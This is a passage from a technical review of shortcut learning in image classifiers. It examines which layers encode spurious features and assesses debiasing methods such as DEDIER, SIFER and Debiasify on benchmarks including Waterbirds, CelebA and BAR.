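The measure is zero when the distributions are identical. Sourget and colleagues describe the design as comparing a network trained on the original data with one trained on a biased version. This helps separate easy tasks from shortcuts, because an easy task would produce low depths in both networks, while a shortcut should affect only the network trained on biased data. Across several medical datasets, architectures and shortcuts, the layer where a shortcut appeared was correlated with its visual complexity and with how much the network relied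 on it.

A follow-up by Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, shows more clearly what happens in the layers. They trained ResNet-18 networks to detect pneumothorax in 2,914 chest X-rays, with a planted shortcut that matched the label perfectly. The shortcut was either faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square that moved from image to image. They fitted linear probes to the intermediate layers and measured confidence as the distance of a probe's predicted probability from 0.5.

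The network trained with noise was extremely overconfident from the earliest layers, compared with a network trained on clean images. With either kind of square, the overconfidence became large only in later layers, yet the networks relied on the squares almost completely. With noise or the fixed square, the share of diseased patients that a network detected was 100 percentage points higher when the shortcut pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one. With the moving square, the difference was 99 points. A shortcut can therefore dominate a network's answers without showing up strongly in its early layers.

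Reliance varied more between shortcuts when the correlations were weaker. When the shortcut matched the label in 75% of training X-rays, the differences were 45 points for noise, 39 for the fixed square and 20 for the moving one. This fits the idea that networks rely more on simpler shortcuts. The pattern was less clear for photographs of skin lesions, with differences of 25, 27 and 19 points.

The square appeared late in these networks, whereas a white patch settled the answer at about layer 1 in KMNIST. The probes probably explain part of the difference. Boland and colleagues averaged each channel over the whole image before classification, so a small square would have little effect on the result, while noise would change every position. Murali and colleagues used nearest neighbours and kept some information about position. The images also differed, since a patch takes up much more of a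 tiny KMNIST character than a small square does of an X-ray.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts. They fitted 17 linear probes to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. On pneumothorax images, the probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the encoder's 16 blocks, then rose for diseased patients. They take this as a sign that chest drains, like planted squares, appear late. In a second dataset, confidence rose at block 3, which they link to differences between scanners.

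Neither result is conclusive. Confidence rose at block 13 for diseased patients both with and without drains, so the probes may have been detecting the disease. The AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). The researchers also inspected five images labelled as having no drain and found a drain in three of them. The scanner result involves a test group with only four diseased patients, and images from one scanner also had an "R" printed in the corner. Still, the late rise in confidence does not support the idea that drains act mainly in the first few layers.

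Evidence from sound recordings suggests that a shortcut can affect classification in the first layers and have a larger effect by the last. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested networks that learn new sound classes from a few examples, where the background noise acts as a shortcut. With five examples per class, changing the background reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 points when the researchers classified sounds from the first block of a 12-layer ResNet. The loss grew to about 10 points at the end of the network.

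Murali and colleagues hope that prediction depth will eventually help engineers find the layers responsible for a shortcut and remove it there. That would be difficult if shortcut learning is spread throughout the network, as Tsoy (2025) found in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*.

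## Which layers take up the shortcut: evidence from retraining parts of a network

Tsoy and co-author Nikola Konstantinov reached that conclusion by training some parts of a network on data with a shortcut and other parts on data without one. This method estimates how much harm a given part does by counting the extra errors that disappear when that part never learns from the shortcut. A probe can show that a layer contains a shortcut feature, but not how much harm the layer does. The results only partly support the early-layer view. Networks take up shortcut features before the final layer, but often well past the middle, and the location varies with the shortcut and the architecture.

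### Two networks that share blocks

Each experiment uses a clean version of a dataset, in which the shortcut feature doesn't predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it nearly always does. A network trained on the skewed version makes more errors on clean test images, and the method divides this increase among groups of layers, called blocks.

Suppose the first three of a network's six blocks are to learn from clean data and the last three from skewed data. The researchers train two networks in parallel from the same starting weights, repeating three steps:

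1. Draw a batch of clean images and the skewed counterpart of that batch.
2. Update the first network, called the anchor, on the clean images and the second on the skewed images.
3. Copy the anchor's first three blocks into the second network, which erases whatever those blocks have just learned from the skewed images.

In the second network, three blocks have learned only from clean images and three only from skewed ones. To get the opposite combination, the researchers train the anchor on skewed data instead.

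In parallel training, every block trains for the same number of steps with the same optimiser, and only the data differ. Refitting part of a network after training, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the last layer, would be simpler, but a block that learns from finished features may learn differently from one that develops alongside its neighbours.

### Encoding and forgetting

The simplest case has two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier that turns its features into an answer. Let er(S, C) be the error on clean test images when the extractor has learned from skewed data and the classifier from clean data, with the other combinations written the same way. Tsoy and Konstantinov define two quantities for the extractor:

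spurious feature encoding = er(S, S) − er(C, S)

core feature forgetting = er(S, C) − er(C, C)

Encoding is the error that a clean extractor would remove while the classifier is still trained on skewed data. Forgetting is the error that a skewed extractor adds even when the classifier is trained on clean data. An example with invented error rates shows how the two differ.

| Extractor | Classifier | Error on clean images |
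|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 5% |
| Clean | Skewed | 8% |
| Skewed | Clean | 9% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 25% |

The shortcut adds 20 percentage points of error. Encoding by the extractor accounts for 25 − 8 = 17 points (85%), and forgetting accounts for 9 − 5 = 4 points (20%). These shares don't have to add up to 100% because they come from two separate ways of dividing the same 20 points. In the first, the remaining 3 points measure how much the skewed classifier underuses the core feature when it has a clean extractor, and in the second, the remaining 16 points measure how much the skewed classifier amplifies the shortcut.

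The same formulas work for any group of blocks B in a longer network:

enc(B) = er(all skewed) − er(B clean, rest skewed)

fgt(B) = er(B skewed, rest clean) − er(all clean)

Tsoy and Konstantinov divide both measures by the total increase in error. They first apply the measures to one block at a time, then start with only block 0 in B and extend B towards the output, recording how much each new block adds.

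### Three shortcuts and four architectures

The first shortcut is a watermark on each CIFAR-10 photograph, a small handwritten digit blended into the top left corner at either a quarter or three-quarters strength. The digit is random in the clean version and usually matches the class in the skewed version. The second shortcut is the background in Waterbirds, which is also random in the clean version.

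The third is gender in CelebA, which the researchers skewed by changing which photographs the network saw instead of editing them. The clean version has equal numbers of men and women with each hair colour. To skew it, they replaced blond men with blond women, and non-blond women with non-blond men. They applied each skew to either 15 out of 16 images or 127 out of 128, and the results below use the higher rate unless stated otherwise.

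The networks were VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T (a more modern convolutional design) and DeiT-Ti (a small vision transformer). In the main experiments, all four started from ImageNet weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks. Block 0 is the first convolutional layer, blocks 1 to 4 contain the middle layers, and block 5 is the final linear layer.

The increase in error varied widely. With the strong watermark, VGG-11's error on clean images rose from 7.2% to 52.4%, while ConvNeXt-T's rose from 1.9% to 11.6%. On Waterbirds and CelebA, error rose by about 10 to 23 points.

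### No single block explains the damage

If a shortcut entered through one block, keeping that block clean should prevent nearly all the extra error. In the watermark experiment, the closest result came from keeping block 3 of ConvNeXt-T clean, which prevented 76%. Tsoy and Konstantinov write that no block contributed much more than the others, but that description fits ConvNeXt-T poorly, since its next highest figure was 44%.

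The contributions of single blocks also don't sum to 100%. For DeiT-Ti and the watermark, the six blocks' encoding figures total about 151%. This can happen when the full effect requires several blocks acting together, so that keeping any one of them clean prevents much of the same damage. Forgetting shows the opposite pattern. When one block came from the skewed network and the other five learned from clean data, the error rose by no more than 10% of the full increase in any of the four networks, and usually by far less. A skewed block seems to do little harm unless other blocks are skewed too.

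On CelebA, keeping any one block of DeiT-Ti clean prevented at most 7% of the damage, presumably because the other blocks could learn to use gender without it. In VGG-11, keeping block 4 clean raised the error on clean images from 21.3% to 32.5%. The researchers suggest that the clean block was poorly suited to carrying the shortcut, so the blocks around it mixed shortcut and core features and damaged the core ones.

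### Where the shortcut enters

Because the blocks interact, the cumulative results are more informative. The table shows how much of the total encoding each part of the network added as the clean section grew from the input towards the output. The last column shows the share of forgetting that the final layer added.

| Shortcut and network | Encoding, blocks 0–2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Forgetting, block 5 |
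|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, DeiT-Ti | 81% | 15% | 4% | 0% | 81% |
| Watermark, ResNet-18 | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% | 76% |
| Watermark, VGG-11 | 19% | 72% | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Watermark, ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 68% | 3% | 0% | 81% |
| Background, DeiT-Ti | 51% | 25% | 25% | 0% | 69% |
| Background, ResNet-18 | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% | 67% |
| Background, VGG-11 | 33% | 52% | 15% | 1% | 67% |
| Background, ConvNeXt-T | 25% | 62% | 13% | 0% | 80% |
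| Gender, DeiT-Ti | 16% | 19% | 59% | 7% | 85% |
| Gender, ResNet-18 | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% | 80% |
| Gender, VGG-11 | 13% | 28% | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| Gender, ConvNeXt-T | 5% | 18% | 59% | 18% | 88% |

The watermark in DeiT-Ti is the strongest evidence for the early-layer view. Blocks 1 and 2 each added about 40% of the encoding. As the clean section grew to include them, the error on clean images fell from about 17% to 12% and then to 6%. In the three convolutional networks, the largest share of the watermark encoding came from block 3. For gender, about 60% of the encoding came from block 4, just before the final layer, in all four architectures. The first three blocks supplied more than half of the encoding in only two of the twelve cases, both in DeiT-Ti.

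The order fits what people would expect from the images, because a digit in a fixed corner is a simple pattern, while gender in a photograph depends on many facial cues. It also agrees with Boland and colleagues' results on chest X-rays, where noise showed up in earlier layers than small squares.

However, the cumulative method tends to place encoding late. Suppose blocks 1 and 4 could each pick up the shortcut without the other. When only block 1 is clean, block 4 still picks it up, so the error falls only once block 4 is clean too, and the method attributes the encoding to block 4. Something like this probably happened with gender in DeiT-Ti, where block 4 added 59% in the cumulative test but prevented only 2% of the damage when it was the only clean block. Late encoding therefore shows how far into the network a shortcut can still enter, but earlier blocks in an ordinary network may have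 been using it too.

Even so, clean early layers gave limited protection. When the first three blocks of VGG-11 learned only from clean data and the rest from images with the strong watermark, the network still misclassified about 44% of clean images. On test images where the digit always matched the class, its error was 0.3%, the same as for a fully skewed network. The later blocks had learned to use whatever trace of the digit the early blocks passed on, even though the early blocks' training had not favored detecting it.

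A layer can also carry a shortcut without adding to the encoding figure, because Tsoy and Konstantinov's method detects only differences between clean and skewed training. If a pretrained first layer already responds to the colours of water and forest, and fine-tuning barely changes it on either dataset, its contribution will be close to zero. *SpurAudio* instead measures what is available to a classifier at each layer, using sound recordings. In Conv64F, a small convolutional network, changing the background noise reduced accuracy by 5 to 10 points when the researchers classified sounds from any layer, including the first.

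Training from random weights gave a larger role to the first layer of DeiT-Ti, which supplied 24% of the encoding for the strong watermark and 75% for the weak one, though the weak watermark did much less damage. Convolutional networks trained from random weights encoded the watermark later than fine-tuned networks did, and the background earlier. In ResNet-18, the first layer's share of background encoding rose from 7% to 17%. Some of the late encoding in the table may therefore come from ImageNet training, but training from random weights didn't move encoding to the early layers in every case.

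### What explains the differences

Across the fine-tuned networks, the dataset explained 46% of the variation in where encoding occurred, the architecture explained 26%, and the frequency of the skew explained less than 1%. The most important factors for forgetting were the optimiser (34%) and the frequency of the skew (21%).

The November 2025 version of the paper gives conflicting figures for these factors in combination. In the introduction, dataset and architecture together explain 87.0% of the variation in encoding, and frequency and optimiser together explain 62.3% of the variation in forgetting. In the results section, the figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. Both pairs support the same broad conclusion for fine-tuned networks. But in networks trained from random weights, the optimiser explained only 2% of the variation in forgetting, so its importance may be specific to fine-tuning.

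An earlier workshop paper, Tsoy and Konstantinov's *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, suggests that the depth at which a shortcut acts depends on how it correlates with the classes as well as how it looks. They planted patches in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and trained convolutional networks on them. A patch had more effect on deeper layers if it appeared on every image of a class instead of only some, or if it affected one class instead of several. So two equally simple patches can harm a network at different depths because of how they are distributed across the training data.

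### Most of the forgetting is in the final layer

In the fine-tuned networks, the last block, a single linear layer that can only weight the features it receives, added between 67% and 88% of the forgetting. So if blocks 0 to 4 learn from skewed data and the last block learns from clean data, most of the extra errors disappear. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, this combination would reduce the error from 18.2% to about 7.4%, compared with 2.1% for a network trained only on clean data.

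"Forgetting" is therefore a misleading name for much of this effect. The core features must still be present before the final layer, or a clean final layer could not use them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found this by changing the test images. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they placed the birds on a plain grey background. The network could recognise the birds, but gave too much weight to the background when there was one.

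The final layer does little harm by itself. When the first five blocks learned from clean data and only the final layer learned from skewed data, almost none of the damage appeared for the watermark or the background (the zeros in the table's block 5 column), but up to 18% of it appeared for gender. The final layer does harm mostly when earlier layers have made the shortcut easy to use.

The experiments support one part of the early-layer view, which is that networks first encode the shortcut and then, mostly at the end of the network, stop using the core feature. This order isn't very surprising, since a linear layer can reweight features but can't extract new ones. It also doesn't determine where the encoding happens, which can be anywhere from the first few blocks to the one before the output.

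The experiments can't show at which layer the prediction for a particular image settles, because they count errors over a whole test set. A landbird classified as a waterbird counts as one error whether its prediction settled at block 1 or block 5. A network could have an early peak in prediction depth and still have most of its encoding in block 3. Measuring prediction depth in the partly clean networks would connect the two kinds of evidence, but Tsoy and Konstantinov didn't do this.

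### Choosing which layers to change

If shortcuts enter at different layers, engineers may need to treat different layers in each case. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this by retraining networks on skewed data while changing the training settings for one or two blocks at a time. They raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of three, or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) by a factor of ten. In a separate test, they froze every block except one.

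The encoding and forgetting figures helped predict which changes to the learning rate would reduce the damage, and which block to leave unfrozen. A statistical model using these figures, together with markers for the first and last blocks, explained 54% of the variation in results for lowering the learning rate, 36% for raising it, and 32% for freezing. The figures did not help predict the effect of weight decay.

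Research on adapting networks to new data offers similar evidence. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) updated only some of a pretrained network's layers and matched or beat the usual fine-tuning methods. Updating the first few layers worked best for corrupted images, while updating other layers worked best for other kinds of change in the data. Their aim was to adapt a network using a small set of new examples, not to stop it from learning a shortcut in the first place.

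Protecting the feature extractor from skewed data also raises error while the shortcut still holds. On images where the watermark always matched the class, DeiT-Ti's error was 0.3% after fully skewed training and 3.4% when only the final layer had learned from skewed data. An engineer who tests only on such images would prefer the network that relies on the watermark.

The larger practical problem is that the method needs a clean version of the training data to find the blocks responsible, and an engineer who had that data could train the network on it instead.

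## Reading labels from early layers to find and suppress shortcuts

An engineer without clean data can still check how well an early layer predicts the training labels. A small auxiliary classifier attached to that layer predicts a label for every training image, and this prediction is called an early readout. The images the classifier gets wrong may be exceptions to a shortcut, and the features it uses to get the others right may include the shortcut. DEDIER gives more weight to the images that the classifier gets wrong. SIFER tries to erase from the early layers whatever lets the classifier predict the label. Both methods improved accuracy on images that conflict with a shortcut, but their use of early layers may explain only part of the improvement.

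### Confident errors

In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one epoch and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. The early-layer classifiers misclassified nearly all the bias-conflicting images, while the final layer got many more of them right. Results on CelebA were similar.

The early readouts were also more confident in these errors than in their other errors. Confidence in the paper is the difference between the two highest probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a confidence of 0.8.

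However, only about 10 to 20% of the misclassified images were bias-conflicting. Waterbirds has 240 bias-conflicting training images, so finding nearly all of them at that precision means flagging between 1,200 and 2,400 images, roughly a quarter to a half of the training set.

Some of these errors probably have little to do with the background. About 77% of the training images show landbirds, so a readout that always predicted "landbird" would misclassify every waterbird over land. It would classify landbirds over water correctly, so class imbalance can't explain the whole result. Rarity may matter too, since *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) treats minority images as atypical examples, which networks often memorise in their last few layers. The one-epoch test also can't separate the effects of early layers from those of early training.

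### Turning errors into weights

DEDIER uses the readouts in distillation, where a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student's loss is

L_student = Σ [(1 − λ) L_label + λ · w · L_teacher]

L_label compares the student's output with the true label, and L_teacher compares it with the teacher's output. Tiwari and colleagues set λ to 1, so the student learns only from the teacher, and the true labels matter only through the weight w. An image has a weight of 1 if the early readout classifies it correctly. Otherwise, its weight is

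w = exp(β · margin^α)

The settings chosen for Waterbirds were α = 0.05 and β = 4. With these, a wrong answer with a margin of 0.8 gets a weight of exp(4 × 0.8^0.05), or about 52. A margin of 0.2 still gives about 40, and even a near tie with a margin of 0.01 gives 24. The weight therefore depends much more on whether the answer is wrong than on how confident it is. With α = 0.5, margins of 0.8 and 0.2 would give weights of about 36 and 6, yet worst-group accuracy was similar in the sensitivity tests (89.5% compared with 90.3%), so weighting errors by confidence seems to add little.

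The researchers retrain the auxiliary classifier and recalculate the weights after every epoch, so the weights change as the student learns. The averages over training were as follows.

| Waterbirds group | Training images | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 3.2 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 10.6 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 39.1 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 49.0 |

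The DEDIER paper appears to swap the two kinds of bird in its version of this table. The names here are based on the group sizes in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), which match those of the original dataset.

Such an imprecise detector can still help because bias-conflicting images make up 5% of the training set but about 31% of the total weight, calculated by multiplying each group's size by its weight. The weights also depend on how common the label is, so DEDIER partly corrects for rare labels as well as for shortcuts. Waterbirds over water had more than three times the weight of landbirds over land, although the background matches the bird in both groups. On CelebA, blond women had a mean weight of 7.8 and dark-haired men 1.3, although neither group conflicts with the shortcut.

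### How much the early layer contributes

The student was a ResNet-18 and the teacher a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, the student reached 33.8% worst-group accuracy with ordinary training, 84.9% with plain distillation and 89.8% with DEDIER. The teacher reached 91.4%. Copying the teacher without any early readout accounts for 51 of the 56 points that DEDIER gained over ordinary training.

That teacher was trained with Group DRO, which reduces the loss on whichever group is doing worst and so needs a group label for every training image. Tiwari and colleagues also used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. DEDIER needs no group labels to train the student, but an engineer could not reproduce this experiment without any.

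DEDIER's gains over DeTT, another weighted method, were smaller. DeTT also gives extra weight to misclassified images, but it finds them using the final output of a separate network, and it copies the teacher's last layer into the student. DEDIER's worst-group accuracy was 2.3 points higher than DeTT's on Waterbirds and 0.1 points higher on CelebA. On two text datasets, the gains were 1.0 and 3.3 points.

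Moving the readout within DEDIER tests the early layers more directly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to fall as the readout moved towards the output, and all three earlier positions did better than the last. Tuning selected the earliest position for three of the four datasets and the second-earliest for the fourth. This is good evidence that early layers help find exceptions, at least in these networks.

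The student's later layers corrected answers that an early readout got wrong, so the early layers don't necessarily determine the student's answer. The early readout kept misclassifying many bias-conflicting images throughout training, while the student's final accuracy became similar across the groups. By the end, the student's worst group on Waterbirds was one in which the background matched the bird.

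Fasth and Singh (2025), in *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits*, tested a modified version of DEDIER on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words act as a shortcut. Average accuracy was 83.5% with the auxiliary classifier on the third of the student's six layers and 83.2% with it on the last. This small difference is weak evidence for using early layers, and they don't report worst-group accuracy. The experiment is also not a replication of DEDIER, because their version gives more weight to examples on which the auxiliary classifier is uncertain, whereas DEDIER gives the most weight to confident errors.

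### The feature sieve

DEDIER needs training data with exceptions to the shortcut. If every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, a readout that used the background would make no errors, so there would be nothing to reweight. SIFER, the "feature sieve" that Tiwari and Shenoy introduced in 2023, can work without such exceptions because it changes the features themselves, alternating between two steps.

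1. **Identify.** The main network trains as usual, while an auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the activations at an intermediate layer. Its gradients do not reach the main network, so it has to use features that are already there.
2. **Erase.** After a set number of batches, the auxiliary network is frozen, along with the later part of the main network. Training then changes only the layers beneath the auxiliary network, pushing its output towards an equal probability for every label.

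The erasing step minimises the forgetting loss

L_f = −(1/n) Σ log p_k

where n is the number of labels and p_k is the auxiliary network's probability for label k. With two labels at 95% and 5%, the loss is about 1.52. It reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both are at 50%. Pushing the auxiliary network towards wrong labels would be less useful, because reliably wrong answers still contain information about the right ones.

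A single erasing step might only hide a feature. The early layers could rearrange their activations so that the frozen auxiliary network no longer detects the feature, though a new auxiliary network would. Returning to the first step lets the auxiliary network detect it again. Elazar and colleagues repeated their deletions from BERT for a similar reason.

SIFER targets any feature that the auxiliary network can use to predict the label at the chosen layer, even the core feature, because it has no separate test for whether a feature is a shortcut. Tiwari and Shenoy therefore use validation accuracy to choose the auxiliary network's position and size, the strength of the forgetting loss, and how often to apply that loss. They do this partly because the simple feature may be the best predictor in some datasets.

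### Erasing a digit does not guarantee learning a vehicle

Tiwari and Shenoy first probed a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-MNIST, whose images combine a digit and a vehicle. After ordinary training, a linear probe could partly recover the vehicle from earlier layers, but less well from later ones, where the digit dominated. SIFER made the digit harder to decode in the early layers and the vehicle easier to decode in the later ones.

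Next, they randomised one feature at a time, much as Shah and colleagues had done. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the network relied on the randomised feature. They also added a second dataset of coloured digits, where every 0 is red and every 1 is green.

| Dataset and training | Easy feature randomised | Hard feature randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ordinary | 57.0% | 92.2% |
| Coloured digits, SIFER | 99.5% | 58.1% |
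| Digits and vehicles, ordinary | 58.1% | 100% |
| Digits and vehicles, SIFER | 62.4% | 48.9% |

On the coloured digits, SIFER moved the network from colour to shape almost completely. On the digits and vehicles, accuracy was at chance when the vehicle was random, so the network no longer relied on the digit. But it had not learned the vehicle well either, because it classified only 62.4% of images correctly when the digit was random, about four points more than after ordinary training.

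The validation data also determined which feature SIFER suppressed. For these results, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings using validation images in which the easy feature was random. When they made the hard feature random instead, SIFER kept the easy one, with 99.8% accuracy on the digits and vehicles.

### Results on photographs

The photographic benchmarks are harder to interpret because nobody deliberately added the shortcuts. BAR (Biased Action Recognition) has six actions that nearly always appear against typical backgrounds in training, such as climbing on rock, and in unusual settings in the test images, such as climbing on ice. NICO tests animals in unfamiliar contexts. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier ImageNet models misclassified. The networks tested on it here had trained on ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad ImageNet categories.

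| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best competing method | SIFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, validation images from the training set | 35.3% | 64.4% | 65.8% |
| BAR, validation images from the test set | 51.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |
| NICO | 75.9% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| CelebA, bias-conflicting images | 52.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

(The NICO comparison leaves out a method that searched for a better architecture and reached 88.7%.)

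The first row shows SIFER's most impressive result, a 30-point gain in accuracy over ordinary training. The backgrounds in the validation images for that row still matched the actions, so tuning could not directly favor networks that didn't rely on them.

Much of that gap may come from a weak baseline. Changing only the source of the validation images raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 35.3% to 51.9%. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), ordinary training reached 68.0% on a version of BAR where 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) found that its ordinary classifier beat the baselines in earlier papers. In SIFER's own comparison, a network that combined self-supervised learning (learning from images without labels) with ordinary training reached 60.9% on BAR without an early-layer intervention.

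The starting weights also complicate the ImageNet-A result. SIFER started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and that network had probably seen many of the ImageNet-9 photographs with their labels. If the ordinary network started from random weights, pretraining could account for some of the 15-point gain. The version with self-supervised learning reached 34.2%, and the later *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) lists ordinary training at 30.3%.

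SIFER beat the best competing method by 0.5 to 4 points. Small differences between published results call for caution, because when *BiasFlow* (2026) reimplemented several older methods in a single framework, some results differed materially from the published ones.

### Making shallow layers more like deep ones

SIFER makes the label harder to predict from an early layer. In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) do almost the opposite and train a shallow layer to resemble a deep one. They first trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair and other features in CelebA, and found that probes could generally decode gender better from its shallow layers than from its deep ones. This is compatible with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that gender is encoded late, because their method measures the damage from skewed training, not what a probe can decode.

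Debiasify first trains one classifier on a shallow layer and another on a deep layer. It then sorts each class's shallow activations into clusters, usually eight, without using group labels. The hope is that images in a cluster share something other than the label, such as a background. Further training minimises

L = L_label + α Σ D²(P_class, P_cluster) + L_agree

L_label is the average error of the two classifiers, and L_agree penalises differences between their outputs. D measures the distance between the distribution of a shallow cluster and the deep distribution of its class. If landbirds form one cluster for land backgrounds and another for water, pulling both clusters towards the same deep distribution should make the background matter less.

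On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.3% with ordinary training to 87.8%. It was 83.3% without the cluster term, so 10 of the 14.5 points didn't depend on clustering. That part of the gain may have come from training a classifier at the shallow layer and making it agree with the deep layer's classifier, which is close to training an early exit. The choice of shallow layer had a modest effect. Worst-group accuracy was 85.4% with the first stage of the network, 87.8% with the second and 86.4% with the third.

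At least one of the CelebA results must be wrong. For brown hair, the paper gives a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% and an average across groups of 86.2%, but the worst group can't do better than the average. This casts some doubt on the large gain for brown hair, though it doesn't affect the Waterbirds figures.

Boland and colleagues also used distillation to intervene inside the network. They trained a teacher on a small set of medical images without the shortcut, then trained a student on the biased data while making its intermediate probes match the teacher's. This reduced reliance on shortcuts more than matching only the final outputs did. The result supports changing features before the output, though not necessarily in the first layers. Like Tsoy and Konstantinov's method, this one needs some clean data.

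### Does success show that shortcuts are early?

Tuning doesn't always place SIFER's auxiliary network at the earliest layers. Tiwari and Shenoy could attach it after any of the first three stages of a ResNet-18, and tuning selected the first stage for NICO, the second for BAR and CelebA, and the third for ImageNet-9. A shortcut that takes three of the network's four stages to compute is hardly an early-layer feature. The choice of stage may also reflect how much disruption the network can tolerate, since erasing features at a later stage changes more layers.

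The auxiliary network also adds computation. Its depth setting appears to be the number of residual blocks, of which a ResNet-18 has eight. For BAR with in-domain validation, the auxiliary network had four blocks and followed the main network's first four, so its predictions came after eight blocks. For ImageNet-9, it had four blocks and followed the first six, so its predictions came after ten, two more than the main network uses. The erased features were therefore not necessarily ones that a network could use to make a prediction in a few steps. This weakens any argument that SIFER's success is evidence of a speed bias.

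Even where the chosen layer was early, SIFER's gains could have another explanation. Repeatedly disturbing the early layers could act as general regularisation, which reduces overfitting of all kinds. SEAL also disturbed the early layers and improved generalisation, but it moved answers into earlier layers, whereas SIFER tries to keep the label from being readable there. A control that disturbed the same layers by the same amount, without targeting features that predict the label, would help test this, but SIFER's benchmark tables compare it only with ordinary training and other published methods.

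Tuning can also make a gain look more general than it is. In a later account of both methods, *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (2024), Tiwari and Shenoy expect the tuned network to do at least as well as the baseline because the search includes the option of no forgetting. That follows only for accuracy on the validation data. If the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training set, a setting that keeps the shortcut could score best.

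There is little independent evidence on SIFER. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025) propose a modified feature sieve and two other techniques, but they tested these on a custom dataset. A 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared correction methods, all but one of which need group labels, but did not include SIFER. No independent attempt to reproduce SIFER's BAR or ImageNet-A results seems to have appeared by late 2026.

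Methods that don't use early layers can do about as well. Ciranni and colleagues trained an image generator on biased data and used its pictures, which exaggerate the shortcut, to train a deliberately biased classifier. When they trained the final network, they gave more weight to the training photographs that this classifier did poorly on. One version reached 72.8% on BAR and another 39.8% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as SIFER's best figures. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) starts from much stronger models and reports 83 to 88% worst-group accuracy on a version of BAR with 1% bias-conflicting training images.

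Finding the exceptions doesn't require an early layer either. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) applied a fixed disturbance to a fully trained network's inputs and recorded which predictions changed. Predictions for bias-conflicting images changed far more often, presumably because the network had fitted those images one by one instead of by a shared rule. Rebalancing the training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels.

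Retraining only the last layer can be enough to repair a network that relies on a shortcut. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50 retrained this way, using group labels from the validation data. This is higher than DEDIER's 89.8% or Debiasify's 87.8%, although both of those used the smaller ResNet-18. Most core feature forgetting happens in the final layer, so a network can stop relying on a shortcut that its early layers still contain.

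## What happens when a network is made shallower or allowed to stop early

If shortcuts depend on shallow computation, a network with fewer layers, or one that can stop early, should rely on them more because it has less computation available for the core feature. Adding layers should reduce that reliance. Several experiments have changed how much depth a network has or uses, and most of the results go against this prediction, though in each case something other than depth could be responsible.

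### What a shallow network can learn

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, assume that a small, shallow network can learn only surface patterns, which is close to the prediction. They took pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and planted a shortcut, such as a short coloured line, in 30% of the training images. They then trained a network with a single convolutional layer and weighted each image by that network's probability of getting it wrong. The weights distinguished images with the line from those without it about 92% of the time. Weights from a ResNet-56 did so 70% of the time, which is no better than always answering "no line", presumably because the deep network could fit both kinds of image.

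A shallow network makes a good shortcut detector because it can't learn much else, but it doesn't necessarily rely on a shortcut more than a deep network does. When Dagaev and colleagues trained on digits whose colour predicted the label and tested on ordinary digits, a classifier with no hidden layers got 61.7% right and a ResNet-56 got 38.4%. The ResNet was far better at recognising digits by shape, reaching 99.6% when trained on ordinary digits, but it relied more on colour when colour predicted the label. The two models also differ in almost every other respect, and accuracy varied by 8 to 13 points between runs. When trained on photographs with a different texture added for each class, both models fell to about chance on photographs without the texture.

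### OccamNets

*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) expected the opposite of the prediction. Shrestha and colleagues reason that a network using a digit's colour, background and surroundings as well as its shape follows a more complicated rule than one using shape alone, so pressure towards simplicity should remove shortcuts. They are describing the complexity of the whole collection of shortcuts, while Dagaev and colleagues describe each shortcut individually as simple.

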